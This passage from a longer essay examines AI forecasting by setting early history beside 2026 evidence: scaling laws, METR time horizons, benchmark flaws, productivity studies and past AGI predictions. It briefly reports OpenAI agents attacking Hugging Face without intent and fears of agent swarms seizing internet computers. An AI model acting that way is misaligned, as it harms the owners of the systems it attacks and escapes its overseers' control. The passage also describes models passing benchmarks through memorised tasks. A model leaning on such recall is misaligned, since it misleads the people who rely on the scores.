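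The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people were still involved in the process. Networks that recognise photographs look for the same pattern in every part of an image because a person designed them that way, and people chose and labelled the pictures used to train them. Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating what people write, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

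A year after Sutton described this historical pattern, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI measured something similar in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The loss fell smoothly as training compute increased, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

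Those returns are poor but predictable, whereas researchers in the 1960s could not tell in advance whether a larger version of their program would work better, and it usually didn't. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This partly answers Dreyfus's objection about the man in the tree, because the developers had measured how loss changed as models grew instead of assuming that progress would continue. The answer is only partial because loss measures how well a model guesses the next word, and predicting loss doesn't tell us when a model will be able to run a laboratory.

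The curve could also flatten because developers run out of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments, beat a model four times its size that had taken about as much computing to train but used less than a quarter as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so if both grow in step, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032.

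Developers have responded by having models produce practice material and by training them on problems with answers a computer can check. METR's evaluators examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw no evidence of a major limit in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But they said that their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times and that they were not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators considered most useful, so outsiders can't check it.

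Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt worked. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing what to research next. Programmers in the 1960s could only write rules that somebody knew, and developers today have a similar difficulty training systems for goals that nobody can score.

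### Fifty trillion years

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI hasn't published the number. The IBM 704 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take about 53 trillion years, nearly 4,000 times the age of the universe. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 25 times its estimate for GPT-4.

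Moravec's complaint about hardware therefore mostly no longer applies. He estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. One Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in very large numbers, performs about ten times as many in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Matching Sandberg and Bostrom's much higher estimate of 10¹⁸ would take only about a thousand H100s.

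The same numbers also give some support to McCarthy's side of the argument. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thirty-year-old's brain has done about 10²³. GPT-4's training took about 200 times as many, but GPT-4 still could not do many things that a thirty-year-old can. Either Moravec's estimate is too low or present methods learn much less efficiently than people do. If present methods are that inefficient, better ideas would still help a great deal.

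Methods have improved along with the machines. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This matters for forecasts because the growth in computing can't continue indefinitely. Since about 2010, the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, much faster than chips have improved. Developers have made up the difference mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer. If budgets or electricity supplies stop growing so quickly, progress will depend more on better methods.

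### How METR measures progress

Simon had no graph of past progress to extend. Today's forecasters have several, and the one they use most comes from METR. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed comparing AI systems by their time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

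METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI system now makes six independent attempts at each task (about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

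Suppose a model's fitted curve is 1/(1 + *t*/4), where *t* is the task's length in hours. The model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour and its 50 per cent horizon is four hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model itself is usually several times faster.

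| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks. In that series, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by 13 and the faster rate by nearly 300.

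The individual values are less certain than they look in the table. On METR's earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about a third shorter than on the later set. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May the best models could do so many of the longest tasks that METR labelled all values above 16 hours unreliable, because the tasks could no longer show where those models would start to fail.

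A 50 per cent success rate is also low for most jobs. METR reports that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at a similar rate, but it can't measure a 99 per cent horizon without many more very short tasks. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Users who knew in advance which tasks it would complete could rely on it much more than the 50 per cent figure suggests, but they often don't know.

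All the original tasks involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly. METR also compares its human testers to new hires with no prior knowledge of the project. An experienced employee would finish many of the tasks sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that employee's work.

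On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and METR had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks.

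The results were much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so this weakness matters for any forecast in which AI systems take over that research.

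The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work that employees give to AI systems, he finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in this work than METR's chart implies. At OpenAI, the length of task they could handle with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. This is probably the best evidence against simply extending METR's line. It isn't conclusive, because employees who trust a better model may give it harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of the improvement.

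By contrast, METR's investigation at Anthropic concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly estimated that 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, and it was sure that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It also warned that an index built from easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only when models that Anthropic hasn't released are included. If so, the public trend lines leave out some of the most important data.

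Trend lines are an advance on Simon's position, but they are not entirely new. Chess programs had ratings from 1967, when Mac Hack played in tournaments at the level of an ordinary club player. The ratings rose fairly steadily for thirty years until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Anyone who extended that line would have forecast the chess result quite well, but could not have used it to predict when a machine would hold a conversation. METR's tasks cover far more of people's work than chess does, though the November results suggest that they cover judgement least.

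### A billion users

Hardly anyone outside the laboratories used the AI programs of the 1960s. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, later said that the pressure to have something to demonstrate had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages", programs that looked good in demonstrations but did not have enough behind them to work more generally.

More than a billion people now use AI systems in a typical week. This total is approximate, because companies count their own users and many people use several products, but OpenAI alone claimed 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Most were unrelated to work. Nearly 80 per cent asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and only about 4 per cent concerned programming.

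At this scale, developers can't choose which problems their systems face. If a system confused playpens with writing pens, thousands of people would notice within hours. The range of tasks matters even more than the number of users. R1, the expert system at DEC, could only configure computers, whereas a single model today can correct a letter, explain a medical form and write a program.

Wide use is still weak evidence that human-level AI is near. Even millions of requests for recipes don't test whether a system can run a project for a month. People keep using a product for the things it does well and stop asking for the things it does badly, so their satisfaction doesn't show how well it does the tasks they have given up on. They may also fail to notice mistakes. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements back into questions, and was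 disturbed that some users confided in it as if it understood them.

### Builders who ask for restraint

Unlike the Dartmouth organisers, who asked for money and time, many of their successors are asking for limits on AI. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) compares the 1955 proposal with a July 2026 statement called *We Must Act Now*. He observes that the organisers' concerns were all technical and that they wrote nothing about labour, income or economic power. He doesn't accuse them of negligence, because in his view they didn't see these questions as part of the problem they were solving.

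More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the four-sentence statement *We Must Act Now* when Stanford Digital Economy Lab released it. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. The signatories want governments and companies to prepare, as IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'* points out, but they don't ask anyone to slow down.

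A second statement that month, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated research might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace, but did not say when anyone should use them to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause.

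In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that included speed limits on self-improvement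 but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the September essay in general terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". He also mentions the cynical reading, that it was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Warnings about a product's power can impress investors. A limit that binds every company would also do the leaders little harm, since they would keep their lead, and Amodei presents this as an advantage of coordination. But letting METR's staff into the company was a concession Anthropic made alone, which the cynical reading explains less well.

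Builders were also giving warnings long before 2026. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener wrote to the head of the American car workers' union in 1949 to warn that automatic factories would cause disastrous unemployment, so the economic question that Görgen finds missing at Dartmouth was already being discussed. In *Science* in 1960, Wiener argued that people who set a fast machine to work must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what its programmers intend. After the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had intended, Wiener's view looks better than Samuel's.

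Good is a more awkward precursor. He saw the danger of an ultraintelligent machine and wanted it to be docile, but he also wanted it built soon. His 1965 article opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

More of the people building AI are worried now, and their worries have changed. Turing, Wiener and Good were individuals reasoning about machines that did not exist, while the 2026 signatories include the heads of the leading laboratories and can cite incidents. Their worry doesn't make their dates more accurate, since Good was also concerned about control and was wrong about every date he gave. It could make the dates harder to judge. If governments limited the pace of development and human-level AI then arrived later than forecast, we could learn little from the delay about how hard the problem was. Simon's failed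 forecasts are easier to judge because nobody was trying to slow the work down.

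## Which mistakes of the early period can still be made?

Systems that learn from data avoid the problem of writing every rule by hand, but several early mistakes had little to do with hand-written rules and are just as easy to make about neural networks. Researchers took success at chess as a sign of general intelligence. People who saw a good demonstration expected a useful product to follow soon. Some of the boldest forecasts came from researchers who needed money from the people they were trying to impress. Some critics assumed that computers would never do what programs couldn't do in 1965.

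### One model, two scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out by experiment what each control does and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and recorded how many actions they needed.

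When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the model scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one set of runs and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can carry over from one turn to the next.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
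|---|---|---|
| What the model carries over | Notes it chooses to keep | Its own hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed |
| Best score | 62.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Cost of that run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |
| Score with reasoning switched off | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike, while the adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. A person who forgot everything between turns except a page of notes would also play badly, so 62.7 per cent probably understates what Astra can do in ordinary use. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

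Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two scores come from different harnesses and acknowledges that the site had published the comparison itself. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold improvement.

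Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize called Astra's result only meaningful progress towards generalisation, which is more careful than the early researchers were about chess. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it had said in March that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas much of people's work has none of these features.

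### Broken tests

A benchmark can also fail to measure even the narrow skill it covers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and writes a fix. Tests the model can't see then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 candidate problems for mistakes. Companies regularly quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

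The screening missed many flawed problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

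Those 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would have scored about 84 per cent, and the best model had already reached 80.9. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it reproduced details of the software's release notes from memory. OpenAI also tested models from Anthropic and Google. All of them could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or of the original fixes, which they must have seen in training, so high scores reflected memory as well as skill.

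In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, after the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

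A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored about 70 per cent. The best model scored 80.3, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed unstated requirements correctly or written incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch. Human reviewers found such weak tests in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The flaws were there from the start, so they can't alone explain the 57-point rise. Later models may have seen more of the tasks in training, but OpenAI found much less evidence of memorised answers than in SWE-bench Verified. Much of the improvement was probably real, though nobody can say exactly how much.

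### Tests that fell quickly

There is a good reply to anyone who compares these benchmarks with chess. Recent tests have fallen much faster than chess did, including some that people designed to be hard for AI. ARC Prize's own paper on ARC-AGI-3 put the best model at about half a per cent in the spring of 2026, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard harness by September. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (The later figure is for a corrected version of the problem set.)

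Astra achieved both September results. Engineers could build a special machine for chess, so success at chess alone was not evidence of general ability. It is harder to believe that one model has a separate trick for puzzle games, another for mathematics and another for programming.

A high score on a test does not always add to the evidence for general ability. In December 2026, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in a competition on an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had risen from 24 to 91 per cent in a year. Competitors build their entries for that test, so their scores resemble the chess result more than Astra's scores do.

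Companies also know which tests attract attention and can train their models on similar problems. A computer can check the answers in all of these benchmarks, so they cover the kind of work that is easiest to train for. Astra's results are strong evidence of broad ability on problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about work where people disagree about what makes a good answer.

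### More code, but not much more software

People commit a version of the first-step fallacy when they expect a good demonstration, such as SHRDLU's, to lead to a useful product. Programmers do use today's AI tools at work, so economists can measure what programmers produce with them.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many were probably using AI tools privately.

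The increase of up to 180 per cent in coding activity refers to commits, the batches of changes that programmers save as they work. Tools that complete a line of code as someone types raised commits by 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180. The effect varied widely with what the researchers counted. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits, 1.5 times as many projects and 1.3 times as many releases, which are finished versions for people to use.

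Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work between writing code and releasing software. People have to decide what to build, check the code and fit the parts together. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

This illustration assumes that 1 per cent more code, with no more human effort, would raise output by half a per cent. In their model, multiplying code by *A* while human effort stays the same then multiplies output by (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3). Doubling the code therefore raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. This limit explains why a dramatic demonstration of code-writing can have a modest effect on finished software. The limit would disappear if AI could also do the checking and deciding.

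The researchers then looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which might have improved more.

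### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one company. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year.

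Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company had roughly reached its target after ten months. Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Using two stricter methods, they estimated average effects of adoption of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that those methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools for longer.

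The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so rewarding people for pull requests did not lead to smaller ones here, as it may elsewhere. But reviewers had twice as much to deal with. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but it doesn't measure whether code that works now will be hard to maintain later.

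The company was also an unusually good place for AI to succeed, because it paid for the tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment. The researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. They did not measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

### Novices in a laboratory

The gap was wider still in a laboratory trial. By 2025, language models were outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability would help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the steps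 for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. People with language models did better on one task, growing cells, at 69 per cent against 55, though the difference could be chance. They also tended to get further through the other tasks before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

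So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with results like these would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

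The models are old too. Participants mainly used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. The result is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not make novices competent in a laboratory in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with today's models.

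### Is it only a matter of time?

The usual reply to studies like these is that adoption lags behind capability. He and colleagues recall that companies' large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where the companies also reorganised their work and trained their staff, much as factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors. AI tools are spreading unevenly as well. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March 2026. Of these, 81 per cent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents. (Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the idea that most of the benefit is still to come.)

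This reply is sometimes right, but people can use it to excuse any disappointment. Buyers of expert systems could have been told in 1988 to be patient, and they would have waited for nothing. One useful check is whether people get more out of a tool as they gain experience with it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and twice as many after nine. Better models came out during those months, so experience may not explain all of the increase, but the pattern is roughly what we would expect from a lag.

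Hong and colleagues found that people who used the language models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work, but the results don't suggest that practice with the models was all these novices lacked.

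### Forecasts from people who need money

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" (quoted in Muehlhauser). This can happen to fairly honest people, because a laboratory that promises only what it can deliver may lose a grant to one that promises more, and next year everyone has to promise more again. Winston said this during a boom, and he was worried that the new excitement would also end in disappointment.

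AI companies now need far more money than Winston's laboratory did, and it is hard to find anyone well informed about AI who has no stake in it. Within a month of Brockman's remark about AGI, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion. After Astra's launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 GPUs, the kind of chip his company sells, were coming online next. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, which reports the post, is a sceptical column by an engineer building a rival kind of AI product.

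Investors today can check more than the officials who funded AI in the 1960s could, because AI companies now have customers and sales. But they can't tell from sales in 2026 whether a company will have an automated researcher in 2028. To judge claims like that, outsiders still depend heavily on people who benefit if their predictions are believed.

But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a goal by 2028, and the company then announces that it will. If the company would have said so whether or not it was true, the announcement is no evidence either way, and the investor should keep the estimate at 30 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent because the company has something to sell would also be a mistake.

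OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 shows why. GPT-5.6 Sol had an embarrassingly low score in July 2026, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed a harness that did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious motive for its complaint, but it was largely right. After OpenAI changed the settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. In September, ARC Prize also found a large difference between harnesses when it tested Astra, and it decided to publish both kinds of score from then on.

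Sceptics also have motives. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that pursues his alternative to language models, so he too needs investors to believe his account of where AI is going. His argument about sensory data should be examined carefully for that reason, but not rejected because of it.

### Taking a present limit for a permanent one

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus mistook the limits of existing programs for the limits of all computers, and people still make milder versions of this mistake. Before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it expected the number of actions a player needs to "remain a dividing line" between people and AI. It thought that even an AI system that could solve a game would probably need much more trial and error than a person.

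The line lasted about six months. With the adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's expectation was reasonable and still holds for systems that rely on brute force, but once the leading models have worked out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. Astra also kept notes in its own shorthand, a little like algebra, to track objects and plan its moves. Like Dreyfus, ARC Prize had assumed that a weakness of one kind of system would also affect another.

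This failure is milder than Dreyfus's. ARC Prize never claimed that the line would be permanent, and it deserves some credit for reporting, in its own September post, a guess that went wrong.

Citing the laboratory trial as proof that AI can't help novices with practical biology would be a bigger mistake than ARC Prize's. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title and warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. Their finding about mid-2025 models will remain true even if next year's models make beginners competent technicians.

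## What do past forecasts and seventy years of waiting say about the next one?

People who distrust forecasts of human-level AI often cite history rather than technical arguments. They point out that such forecasts have always failed, and that researchers have been trying since 1956 without success. The failed forecasts and the long wait are both evidence, and we can put rough numbers on how strong that evidence is.

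### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of any range, and if someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He had to use judgement in some cases, because "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline. A few people had predicted machines somewhat below or far above human level, and he used their dates without adjusting them.

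The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 26 years when those after 2100 are left out, according to the later paper by Armstrong and colleagues. But 34 of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether in the 1960s or the 2000s. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

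Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a half-serious claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the law did not hold.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's. Of 62 expert predictions, 34 per cent gave dates 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39 per cent of 33 non-expert predictions. The finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a person was an expert. It has one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on something such as a model or an argument, and that column marks exactly 62 predictions.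 An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appear in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Shakey in *Life*, was among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had defined. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general intelligence.

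| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |
| All | 36 per cent | 22 per cent |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups' forecasts no longer look alike. Most of the clustering comes from AGI researchers and futurists. Barely a quarter of the other AI researchers gave a date in the range where forecasts cluster, even though that range now covers fifteen years instead of ten.

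### How a forecast gets into the record

Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from the MIRI collection and found that 46 of them came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, all before 1971. Eighteen came from futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with people who did. The other 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

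The futurists had been reading one another for years, so their eighteen dates are worth much less than eighteen independent opinions. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, including a historian and a mathematician with a Fields Medal, but they all answered at about the same time. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people searching in other circles, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

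Early dates are also more likely to enter such a collection, because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it. They are more likely to make it their career too, which may explain why AGI researchers gave the earliest dates. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that this kind of selection makes experts' dates too early by something like decades.

The earliest forecasts fit this explanation. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection, the six people who made predictions before 1980 probably thought AI was fewer years away than later forecasters did. But according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey were more pessimistic than those six. The gap may therefore be between people who publish dates and people who give them when asked.

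Later writers further filter the record of old forecasts by choosing which ones to quote. Simon's twenty-year forecast is famous because it was bold and wrong, while few people remember Licklider's "10 or 500" years.

A more basic problem with counting failures is that, until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed. Suppose it arrives in 2040, and a hundred forecasters chose dates that average 2040, with the 26-year spread that Armstrong and colleagues found. By 2026, about thirty of those dates would have passed, and all thirty forecasts would have been wrong. A critic could truthfully say that no forecast had come true, even though the group's average was exactly right.

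Some forecasters have already been proved wrong, and a spread of 26 years means that most of the others must be wrong too. The record doesn't yet show whether forecasters as a group are too early or too late.

### How recent forecasts have scored

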